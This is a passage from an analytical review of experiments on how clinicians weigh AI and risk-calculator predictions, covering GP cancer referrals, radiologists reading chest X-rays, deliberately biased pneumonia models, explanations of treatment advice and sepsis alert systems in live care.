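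The GPs had overestimated the risk in 70% of responses, and a partial move down from an overestimate seldom changes the decision. The odds that a GP changed her referral answer were about three times as high after an underestimate as after an overestimate. Kostopoulou and colleagues attribute this to caution, and some GPs wrote that a high figure could change their minds but a low one would not. Caution probably played a part, but GPs who were not especially cautious would show much the same pattern if they moved only halfway from their own estimates to the predictions.

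The GPs' first estimates also moved closer to QCancer's over time, from an average of 17.3 points away in the first session to 15.7 in the second, at least a day later. Several GPs said they had learned how much particular symptoms matter. The improvement is small, and no comparison group judged the cases without the algorithm, so practice alone may explain some of it. If the GPs did learn to weigh symptoms as QCancer does, their estimates became less independent of it, and agreement between the two gives a GP less reason for extra confidence than it did in the first session.

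GPs may also set their own thresholds for referral. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of physicians’ referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*, gave nine of the vignettes, slightly adapted, to 200 GPs who had not taken part in the earlier experiment. These GPs rated each patient's risk as negligible, low, medium or high. After seeing the algorithm's figure, they kept their risk rating in 65% of responses and their answer about referral in 75%. When they changed their answers, they moved more often towards lower risk and away from referral.

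The GPs then answered general questions about referral. Those who saw more benefit for patients in a referral at a given level of risk were more likely to refer, the strongest link the researchers found. Benefits and harms to the health service mattered less, and they detected no effect of benefits or harms to the GP or the practice. GPs who considered a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary referral also referred more. The algorithm did not significantly weaken any of these links. Because the questions came after the vignettes, some GPs may have described values that fitted the decisions they had just made.

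In answer to one question, GPs said how many patients without cancer they would accept referring to find one with it. The median answer was 33, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.9%, almost exactly NICE's figure. But 17% of the GPs would accept 90 or more, a threshold of about 1%. The answers did not reliably predict the GPs' referrals, so they are a poor guide to the thresholds GPs use in practice. They do illustrate how two GPs can both believe a predicted risk of 2% and make opposite decisions without either misusing the prediction. A referral that goes against the guideline is therefore weak evidence of under-reliance.

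### What the vignettes leave out

In a real consultation, the GP may have known the patient for years, or may notice that he looks pale. Such private information makes the right weight on the prediction less than 1, and the vignettes don't test whether GPs would reduce the weight by the right amount. The questions also named bowel cancer every time, although in practice the hard part is often thinking of cancer at all. A real GP can also order a blood test or ask the patient to come back in a week.

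Pálfi and colleagues expect that GPs would end up closer to the algorithm in ordinary practice, where they do not first have to state an estimate. However, the GPs in the experiment may have relied on the algorithm more than they would in practice, because they had volunteered for a study about algorithms and knew that the researchers could compare their answers with the algorithm's.

Hypothetical patients also have no outcomes to check predictions against. QCancer supplied both the advice and the standard of accuracy, so every move towards its figure counted as an improvement. An experiment like this can detect when clinicians rely too little on the advice, but not when they rely on it too much.

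### Radiologists with and without AI

Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 real patients at Stanford University's hospitals, and judged accuracy against a standard that did not come from the AI. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of several findings. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

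The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists read each X-ray only once. Another 33 read the same 60 X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 X-rays first without the AI and then with it. In the second and third versions, the researchers could compare each radiologist's judgements of the same X-ray with and without the AI.

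Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to read every X-ray together with the patient's history, because many chest conditions have no definitive test and relying on follow-up results would have introduced the selective labels problem. A finding counted as present if the experts' average probability was above 50%. A participant's error was how far her probability was from 100% if the finding counted as present, or from 0% if it didn't. The average error was 22 percentage points.

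The clinical history reduced the error by 4%, or a little under one point. This supports the idea that radiologists can use information that the AI lacks. But the experts who set the standard had read the same histories, so some of the improvement may show only that radiologists interpret a history in similar ways.

The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's fell by 18%. The AI's AUROC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the participants, and a formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own probabilities reached 0.88. Readings with the AI took about 4% longer.

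### When the AI helped and when it did harm

The AI predictions had no average effect on the radiologists' accuracy because gains and losses cancelled out. The radiologists lowered their estimates and became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, but they became less accurate when it gave a probability of roughly 20% to 60%.

The AI also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure without it and to harm those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because a radiologist who gives a very low probability on one reading will tend to give a slightly higher one on another, with or without an AI. Confident readers may therefore appear to get worse and unsure ones to improve. Grouping the cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction is the same at every reading.

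Double counting can explain the harm from uncertain predictions, as in the example of the reassuring hip X-ray. About 15% of the readings in the standard were positive, so an AI prediction of 30% looks like evidence for a finding even when it is lower than the radiologist should have expected from the X-ray. When the AI prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, but combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

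The best-fitting version of the updating model gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26 and the radiologist's own estimate a weight of 0.88. Suppose she puts the probability of an opacity at 5% and the AI says 30%. With these weights and a base rate of 15%, she would report about 9%. The weight on her own estimate would by itself raise it from 5% to 7%, because a weight below 1 pulls the estimate towards 50%. The AI's evidence adds the rest.

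Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how someone who treats the AI as independent would adjust, compared with the correct adjustment. In the table, a negative number means the error fell.

| Adjustment if the AI is treated as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Estimated change with correct combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
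| Right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

When each observed change is weighted by its share of readings, the total is close to zero. Correctly combining the AI predictions with their own assessments would have cut the radiologists' average error by about 8 points, or more than a third. That figure is an upper limit on the improvement possible in practice, because the researchers estimated the correct answers with a program that had access to the reference standard for many cases. The sorting also relies partly on the radiologists' own readings, so random variation between readings may have exaggerated some of the differences.

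About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of the experiment that found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. A hospital therefore could not assume that giving the AI to its junior radiologists would make them more accurate.

### Why the two experiments differ

The GPs closed 61% of the average gap between their estimates and the algorithm's, and the radiologists closed about 18%. Part of the difference comes from the study methods, because the GPs revised an answer that was still on the screen, while most of the radiologists judged each X-ray from scratch. The same person's readings of one X-ray vary a little, which keeps some of the gap open. The radiologists' 0.26 is also not comparable with the GPs' 0.54, because the 0.26 multiplies evidence on the log-odds scale, while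 the 0.54 is a weight of advice, which is a share of the distance in percentage points.

The tasks also differed in how much reason they gave participants to defer. GPs seldom express a patient's cancer risk as a number, and their first estimates were often far off, so a GP has little reason to hold on to a guess about whether anaemia means a 5% or 25% risk. Radiologists read X-rays routinely and had just looked at the one in question, so they may reasonably have believed what they saw.

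A clinician with evidence of her own may also be right to move less toward a prediction. The GPs had nothing to add to QCancer's inputs, while the radiologists had their own reading of the image and, in half of the conditions, the patient's history as well. The right weight for them to give the prediction was below 1 and varied from case to case. Their smaller movement is therefore not an error in itself, but they often moved in the wrong direction, which is stronger evidence of error.

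Payment probably explains little of how far clinicians moved toward the predictions. The GPs received £60 whatever they answered. Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference to the results. But the GPs also received detailed feedback comparing their answers with QCancer's, and any who expected this had some reason to agree with QCancer.

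What the two experiments can establish depends most on their standard for a correct answer. If Agarwal and colleagues had treated the AI's prediction as correct, as the GP experiments did with QCancer's, they would have reported an 18% improvement instead of none. The GP experiments are good evidence that doctors will move towards a calculator's figure, but whether this makes them more accurate depends on the calculator. QCancer's earlier validation on real patients is a reason to think it would.

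### Leaving some cases to the AI alone

Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions were no more accurate on average and no faster, so a hospital might do better to divide the cases between radiologists and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues compared three options at each level of the AI's prediction: the AI decides alone, the radiologist decides alone, or the radiologist decides after seeing the prediction. They counted $10 per case for a radiologist's time. From the radiologists' own recommendations, they estimated that a false positive was half as bad as a missed finding, and they then varied how heavily they weighted a missed finding.

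If missing an airspace opacity cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. As that cost rises, more cases go to radiologists, but even at very high costs they would handle only 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI alone did better than assisted radiologists when its prediction was below 20%, but radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain. The division of cases with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 of radiologists' time per case compared with sending every case to an unassisted radiologist.

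If radiologists combined the information correctly, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone at a cost of $10,000 per miss, and most of the rest would go to a radiologist who had seen its prediction. The case for having the AI and radiologists work separately therefore depends on radiologists' errors in combining the information, which training might reduce.

The calculation also handles each finding separately. If the AI rules out an opacity but a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for a fracture, the AI saves much less of her time. Radiologists who know they receive only the cases the AI found difficult may also read them differently, which the experiment did not test.

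The case for letting the AI decide alone also depends on whose judgment sets the standard. The AI outperformed 78% of the participants when Agarwal and colleagues judged everyone against the five Mount Sinai experts, but only 43% to 48% when they used the average opinion of the other participants, even though the two standards agreed on about 89% of the readings. AI assistance brought no average benefit under either standard. Before a hospital lets such a model clear X-rays without a radiologist, it would need to compare the model's decisions with later scans or operations, both in patients the model cleared and in those it flagged.

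## How clinicians respond to wrong predictions and what explanations change

The AI predictions that misled the radiologists in Agarwal's study were mostly uncertain. To study how clinicians respond when a model is badly wrong, researchers usually introduce errors deliberately, either by building a faulty model or by writing false recommendations. They also need to know what the clinicians would have decided without the AI, to distinguish over-reliance from mistakes the clinicians would have made anyway.

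### A pneumonia model that had learned age

The best-known experiment of this kind, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, JAMA, 2023), surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, they worked in 13 American states and took the survey between April 2022 and January 2023.

Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each description gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

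The first two cases came without AI and served as a baseline. The next six came with a model's rating for each diagnosis, and in three of those six the model was systematically biased, as Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and others relied on attributes such as body-mass index. The ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The study randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model, while the other 231 saw only the ratings.

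The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that unaided clinicians were 73% accurate. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

The extra 1.5 points seen when the standard model came with heatmaps are weak evidence that explanations help. Each group made about 2,000 judgements with that model, so the difference between groups would have a standard error of at least 1.3 points even if every judgement were independent. Judgements by the same clinician are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

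The drop in accuracy with the biased model is too big to dismiss as an effect of case order. The unaided cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could have shifted accuracy a little in the later ones. But the standard and biased predictions both came in the six cases that followed, and accuracy differed between them by about 14 points.

Whether such a tool would help a hospital overall depends on how often it is wrong in this way. If a share p of patients receive biased predictions, the average change in accuracy without heatmaps is

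2.9 × (1 − p) − 11.3 × p

which is zero when p is about 20%. A hospital where one patient in ten received a biased prediction would still gain about 1.5 points, but the patients with the attribute that misleads the model would bear all of the harm. In the example of age, those are the oldest patients, and an average over the whole hospital would hide what was happening to them.

### Why clinicians did not correct for age

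One of the heatmaps that the university published came from a model that Jabbour and colleagues had trained to predict age but presented to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. A patient's age is normally in the first line of the record, so these clinicians could see the variable behind the model's errors. A doctor who already knows a patient's age learns nothing more about his lungs from such a score, so in principle she should simply keep her own estimate.

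Suppose an 84-year-old man is short of breath, and a doctor who has read his results and looked at his X-ray puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%. The model predicts 85%, but bases this only on his age. If she moves halfway towards the model's figure, she reaches about 58% and diagnoses pneumonia. She had already allowed for his age in her own estimate, so she has now counted it twice, the second time with far too much weight.

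To avoid this, she has to know that the score depends on age, but its label suggests otherwise. A doctor who sees a pneumonia rating next to a chest X-ray will naturally assume that the model found something in the lungs. If it had, she would be right to treat the rating as new evidence, because a good model might notice a faint shadow she missed. She is mistaken about what the rating is based on, and knowing the patient's age doesn't correct that.

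The heatmap was meant to reveal what the model was relying on. In the published example, the colour covers the collar bones, ribs and spine rather than the lungs, because bone loses density with age. To use this, a doctor has to notice where the colour is, work out that the bones matter because they reveal age, conclude that the rating adds nothing to what she knows, and return to her first estimate. The heatmap directly helps only with the first step, because it marks a place in the image without identifying the property there that influenced the model. Jabbour told the university that a clinician must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The accuracy figures can't show which step failed, but they show that few clinicians completed all four.

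Pneumonia is also more common in old people, so a doctor who worked out that the model was responding to age might have thought this sensible. The fault was in how much weight the model gave age, which a heatmap doesn't show. The error is even harder to detect in an example that Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gave the university. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their diagnoses may learn that women are at lower risk. A clinician who knows the patient is a woman still can't tell from that patient that the score is too low.

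A hospital can find such faults much more easily than a clinician reading one case. In a matched test like the one Badgeley and colleagues used on hip X-rays, a model that has learned only age would have an AUROC of about 0.5 among patients of the same age.

### Explanations of treatment advice

When the inputs form a list, an explanation can name the facts that influenced the prediction, so clinicians don't have to guess what a patch of colour means. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* with 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry. The clinicians chose a drug for hypothetical patients, each described in a few lines that mentioned a previous drug that had not worked and a condition that made some drugs unsuitable.

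Each clinician answered 17 questions. Five had no recommendation and served as the unaided baseline, eight had a correct recommendation, and four had an incorrect one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but presented them as the output of machine-learning models. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). A clinician's score for each answer was the rating the experts had most often given the chosen drug.

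The average score was 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.384 with a correct one and 0.299 with an incorrect one. Only the drop with incorrect recommendations was statistically significant. Clinicians would have scored 0.667 if they had followed every recommendation, but they scored 0.356 overall with recommendations, practically the same as without them.

That average depends on how many of the recommendations were wrong. There were two correct recommendations for every incorrect one, so the small gains from the correct ones and the larger losses from the incorrect ones canceled out. If one recommendation in ten had been wrong, the same scores would have averaged about 0.376, a slight improvement. The conclusion that AI made no difference to these clinicians therefore holds only for an AI that is wrong a third of the time.

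The clinicians also seem to have followed bad advice more than good. Following every correct recommendation would have raised their average score from 0.357 to 1, but the actual rise was 4% of that. Following every incorrect one would have lowered it to 0, and the actual drop was 16% of that. Most clinicians kept their own choice in both cases, so they lost more by ignoring correct advice than by following incorrect advice. Their confidence was almost the same in all three conditions, so they could not have used it to tell when they had been misled.

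The recommendations came with no explanation, one of two real explanations, or a placebo, which was only a statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. One real explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. The other gave prescribing rules written by experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient who cannot sleep.

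| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Incorrect advice with the list of facts gave the lowest score and was the only combination that Jacobs and colleagues reported as significantly below the baseline. A list of true facts about the patient may make a bad recommendation look tailored to her. But the confidence interval for this combination (0.214 to 0.310) overlaps heavily with that for incorrect advice without an explanation (0.250 to 0.345). The experiment gives good reason to doubt that listing facts protects clinicians from wrong advice, but much weaker reason to think that it makes them more vulnerable.

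Some answers may also have been careless. The researchers recruited participants through social media over two days and gave each a $20 gift card. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Even experts who distrusted the recommendations should have matched them more often than that, because most of the recommended drugs were the best choice and a good psychiatrist would often have picked them without help.

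Intensive-care doctors responded more to advice, though explanations again made no measurable difference. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 of them to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Each doctor judged 16 cases, which came with no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses and a ranking of the inputs that had mattered most.

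Doctors who saw the AI's doses prescribed fluid at rates that differed from the unadvised group's by an average of 90 ml an hour. The average difference was 85 ml an hour for doctors who also saw the ranking, and 70 ml an hour for those who saw other doctors' doses. The first two differences were significant, but the third was not. These are absolute differences, which can't be negative, so two groups of doctors would differ by some amount even if neither received advice, and the 90 ml overstates the AI's influence.

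Nobody knows the best dose for such patients, so the experiment has no error rate and can't show whether the advice made prescriptions better or worse. Doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice, and their enthusiasm for AI did not predict this either. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites a similar result, in which experts rated a model's advice as poorer but made about as many errors as non-experts when the advice was wrong. Developers therefore learn very little about how an explanation affects clinicians' decisions by asking whether they like it.

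Two other experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the researchers added a map of the influential areas, though the gain from the map was not statistically significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants saw an AI's advice with one of three kinds of supporting information: how well the model performs in general, which features contributed, or similar examples. They detected between 60% and 62% of infections whichever kind they saw, compared with 10% when they used a standard clinical rule. A statement of the model's general performance therefore seems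 to have worked about as well as an explanation of each prediction. These detection rates alone don't show that participants became more accurate, because they could have detected more infections by diagnosing more people.

### Recording one's own judgement first

If explanations don't help clinicians recognise errors, having them decide before they see the AI's advice might. A doctor who has written down a risk of 30% can at least notice that the model's 85% differs widely. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used this order in a mock intensive-care ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. The 38 physicians examined each patient, stated the doses of fluid and vasopressor they would give, and then saw the AI's recommended doses.

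In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, each physician saw six patients. For two of them, the researchers had written an unsafe recommendation, with an extreme overdose or underdose. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. After seeing each recommendation, the physicians said whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The nurse then followed a script to argue for some of the unsafe doses, but changed a physician's mind only 5% of the time.

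The 83% is a better estimate than the abstract's figure of 92%. The abstract describes the 92% as the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe recommendations, but it is a share of recommendations, and it counts requests for a senior colleague's opinion as rejections. Physicians had made such requests in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, so a request is weak evidence that they had recognised a dangerous dose.

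Stopping 83% of unsafe recommendations looks less reassuring if unsafe recommendations are rare. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only 20 in 1,000 were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, they would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and about 284 safe ones. About three unsafe doses would get through, and only about one stop in 18 would prevent an unsafe dose. Many stops of safe doses may reflect reasonable disagreement, since the best dose is uncertain, but a hospital would have trouble telling those from needless stops.

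The physicians did much better than the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment, and the type of error probably explains much of the difference. A tenfold dose stands out to anyone who prescribes the drug every day, whereas pneumonia is believable in an 84-year-old with respiratory failure. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have made physicians look better at stopping errors than they would be with subtler ones. They also told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the AI on live patients, and asked them directly whether they would stop it. Every group gave its own dose before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show how much the order mattered.

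Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the physicians. These physicians looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, but they didn't look more often at the four on-screen explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor when a recommendation was unsafe. This suggests that they recognised a bad dose by comparing it with the dose they already had in mind, and made little use of the explanations to check it.

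Recognising an error also did not fully stop it from influencing physicians' prescriptions. Festor and colleagues calculated the weight of advice, the share of the distance physicians moved from their own dose towards the recommended one, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician may refuse a dangerous dose and still adjust her own towards it. Because the unsafe doses were extreme, moving the same share of the distance changes what the patient receives by a larger amount.

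Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) found a less expected effect of the order of presentation in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*. They tested PULSE, which combines a language model with searches of the medical literature, on 82 published cases of rare hormonal disorders. Its leading diagnosis was right in 47 cases and wrong in 35. Junior specialists working alone were right in about 28.

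Five junior specialists made their own diagnosis first and then revised it after reading PULSE's answer. Three other specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) had PULSE's answer from the start. Final accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% for those who diagnosed before seeing the answer and 45% to 62% for those who started with it.

The two groups of doctors differed much more in the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong. The published shares imply that each specialist who recorded a diagnosis before seeing PULSE's answer ended up right in at most three of those cases, while doctors who saw PULSE's answer from the start were right in three to 14. The second group also missed more of the cases that PULSE got right. So the doctors who diagnosed first ended up closer to PULSE's answers, whether those were right or wrong.

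This is the opposite of what one would expect if writing down a diagnosis first protected independent judgement. A junior doctor who has just failed to find a convincing diagnosis for a rare disease may be especially ready to accept one that is suggested. But the two groups were different people with different experience, and the paper does not describe random assignment between the two orders. The effect of order therefore needs a proper test, and this result is a poor basis for choosing one order over the other. The GPs who used a cancer calculator also gave their own estimate first, and still moved about halfway to the calculator's figure.

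### What a rate of over-reliance counts

Huang's study and the next one both used mistakes that language models had made on their own rather than planted errors. Such mistakes are more realistic but harder to count. Huang and colleagues report a "misleading rate", the share of a specialist's initially correct diagnoses that she changed to a wrong one after reading PULSE's answer. The denominator includes cases where PULSE was also right and could not have misled her. Suppose she was right in 28 cases at first and PULSE was wrong in four of those. If she gave up her correct diagnosis in two of the four, her misleading rate would be 2 in 28, or 7%, although PULSE misled her in half of the cases where it could have.

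The denominator matters even more in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which reports over-reliance of 23.9%. Three physicians ranked three AI systems' answers to each of 315 difficult cases with medical images, mostly from examinations and textbooks. The systems were OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search, o3 without tools, and an older model, GPT-4o. The researchers counted over-reliance whenever a physician ranked an incorrect answer first.

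The version with tools gave about 205 incorrect answers, and physicians ranked 49 of them first. Those 49 are 24% of its incorrect answers, 32% of its 154 answers that physicians ranked first, and 16% of all 315 cases. Only the first percentage appears in the paper.

None of them measures over-reliance, because physicians had to rank one of the three answers first, even if all three were wrong. Ranking the least bad answer first shows a preference between AI systems, but it doesn't show that a physician would harm a patient by relying on one. Random ranking would have put about a third of the incorrect answers first, which is more than the physicians did. The researchers asked physicians to consider whether they would adopt an answer in practice, but did not record what they would have decided without it.

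### More confidence in an interpretable tool

Explanations can also be interactive, letting clinicians look up the facts behind a prediction instead of reading a fixed list. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, which predicts death within a year for patients on dialysis and premature birth for women expecting more than one baby. AICare shows how a patient's risk has changed from visit to visit and which laboratory values contributed, and a language model adds a written summary.

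The 16 participants included senior physicians, nurses and medical students, 13 from nephrology and three from obstetrics. Each judged five real cases with AICare and, as an unaided control, five from a plain summary of the same records. With AICare, they found the work less demanding, and their confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Both changes were statistically significant.

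The researchers compared accuracy for only eight of the participants, all from one hospital. These eight gave 29 correct answers out of 40 (72.5%) with AICare and 25 out of 40 (62.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). With AICare, the five senior clinicians improved from 14 correct answers to 20, while the three junior ones went from 11 down to 9 out of 15. Zhu and colleagues discuss a danger that junior staff accept such a tool's output passively, which may well be true, but a difference of two answers is not evidence for it.

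AICare's predictions were right for eight of the ten cases, according to the paper. The paper doesn't report how participants did on the two cases AICare got wrong, which would show whether they relied on it too much. The model's reported sensitivity and specificity also fit three patients who died and seven who survived, but the paper's description of that hospital's cases lists five of each.

There is therefore no evidence that clinicians' judgement improved along with their confidence. The added confidence may be justified, since someone who can see a patient's albumin falling over six visits has a clearer view of the record than someone reading a table. But researchers and hospitals should not treat greater confidence as a benefit in itself, because clinicians in Jacobs's experiment were just as confident when incorrect advice had lowered their scores.

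The interactive display exposed some errors. One chief physician noticed that the written summary flagged a digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none, and said that a doctor can't trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. An explanation can reveal this kind of mistake because the record directly contradicts it, whereas the age-based pneumonia model's output contained no false statement that a doctor could look up.

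### Stated uncertainty and feedback

Another way to warn clinicians would be to show them how uncertain the model is. None of these experiments compared the same advice with and without a statement of uncertainty, so the evidence is indirect. Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities, which already express uncertainty, and it was the uncertain ones that made them less accurate. Nagendran and colleagues showed doctors recommended doses without a range, and suggest that the doctors might have followed them more closely with one. In Festor's experiment, one of the four explanations showed how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, but the physicians saw it together with the other three.

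Each top recommendation in Jacobs's experiment also showed a 70% to 80% chance that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months, whether the drug was a good or bad choice. The researchers did this to keep the conditions comparable, but it resembles what a faulty model does. A model that has learned to detect age instead of pneumonia will give a very confident prediction for an 84-year-old, because his age is easy to see in the image. Its stated uncertainty comes from the same training data as its prediction and would not reveal the fault. Uncertainty displays are more promising for cases unlike anything in the training data, provided that the developers have checked that the model reports more uncertainty for them.

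Feedback on past predictions could teach clinicians when to discount a model, but the experiments with planted errors gave them little chance to learn this. Jacobs and colleagues labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model so that nobody could form an opinion of any one model's accuracy. Festor's experiment always began with a safe recommendation to establish some trust in the system. The GPs who used the cancer calculator seemed to learn to agree with it, but nothing in that experiment could have taught them to spot its errors.

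In practice, a clinician would also need many cases to notice that a model is weak for one group. Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients in general but for only 60% of those over 80. Among 20 patients over 80 whose diagnoses a doctor later learned, she would expect 12 correct predictions instead of 16, and chance alone moves such counts by about two in either direction. She would also have to remember which patients were over 80. A hospital that pools several hundred patients can measure the difference reliably and tell its staff that the model is weak for this group. Such a warning would have given Jabbour's clinicians the fact they lacked, and it seems more promising than a better heatmap, although none of these experiments tested it.

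### The American rule on reviewing the basis

American law relies on clinicians' ability to check a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must be meant to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on the recommendations themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies the law, issued guidance that called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's account of Jabbour's study.

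Jabbour's experiment is often the first evidence cited against this idea, but it doesn't test the exemption directly. The Act's exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a model that reads chest X-rays would count as a device whatever explanation came with it. Jacobs's experiment is a closer test, because it used treatment recommendations with explanations that named facts in the patient's record. Clinicians who could review those facts still scored lower with wrong advice than with no advice.

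A defender of the rule could reply that four facts from the history are not the basis of a recommendation, because they don't explain why a psychiatrist should favour one drug over another. The prescribing rules in the same experiment are closer to a basis she could check against her own knowledge. When the advice was wrong, psychiatrists shown these rules scored 0.327, closer to the unaided score of 0.357 than with any other explanation. The difference from the other explanations is small enough to be chance, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits the general argument because a doctor can disagree with a stated rule much more easily than with a list of true facts.

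The rule also concerns what clinicians are able to do and what the developer intends, but patients are affected by what clinicians actually do. In Festor's experiment, the physicians had four explanations on the screen and no time pressure, but they did not look at the explanations more when the advice was dangerous. They stopped most of the unsafe doses anyway, apparently because their own knowledge of the patient and the drug let them judge the advice independently, without relying on the option to review the software's reasoning.

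Clinicians may not be able to usefully review the basis for a prediction when the model has many inputs. A clinician can read that a blood culture order raised a patient's sepsis score, but she can't tell whether the model gave the order the right weight. Judging that requires outcomes from many patients, which developers and hospitals have but she doesn't. To address reliance, a rule could require developers to show how often clinicians follow the software's wrong recommendations when they can see the reasons for them, using an experiment with a control group that works without the software.

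## What happens when predictions are used in live care

Experiments with written cases end when the clinician gives an answer. On a ward, a prediction has to reach someone with time to act, and the action has to help the patient. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (2026), a review of randomised trials, describes monitoring ward patients as a process from collecting data to delivering a response. The benefit of monitoring may depend on that whole process, not just on the algorithm's accuracy.

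Studies of live systems measure different effects. Some count how often clinicians respond to an alert. Others record whether care changed, such as whether patients got antibiotics sooner, and a few compare deaths or time in hospital. A system can do well on one of these measures and have almost no effect on the next. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 150 would die without the software. It raises an alert for 400 of the patients before anyone has started treatment, and staff open 360 of those alerts, a response rate of 90%. They treat 100 patients sooner than they otherwise would have, which reduces deaths from 150 to 145.

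The hospital could confirm the 90% response rate within weeks. But even a trial that randomised individual patients would need nearly 80,000 people with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in deaths. This may be one reason why few studies look beyond diagnostic accuracy. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, examined what happened in practice.

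### Prompt and late responses to sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), sepsis software from Johns Hopkins University, screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals over two years. Of these, 9,805 (2.1%) involved sepsis. A doctor or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, evaluated 89% of its alerts. That response rate is very high, but it counts every alert a clinician considered, whether or not they confirmed it by agreeing that the patient probably had sepsis.

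Use of the tool was also associated with treatment about 1.85 hours earlier for septic patients. Some of that difference may exist because doctors used the tool after deciding to treat, in which case the alert didn't speed up their decision. A doctor who has already decided to give antibiotics has good reason to open the alert and confirm it, while a doctor who doubts the diagnosis will leave both the alert and the antibiotics until later.

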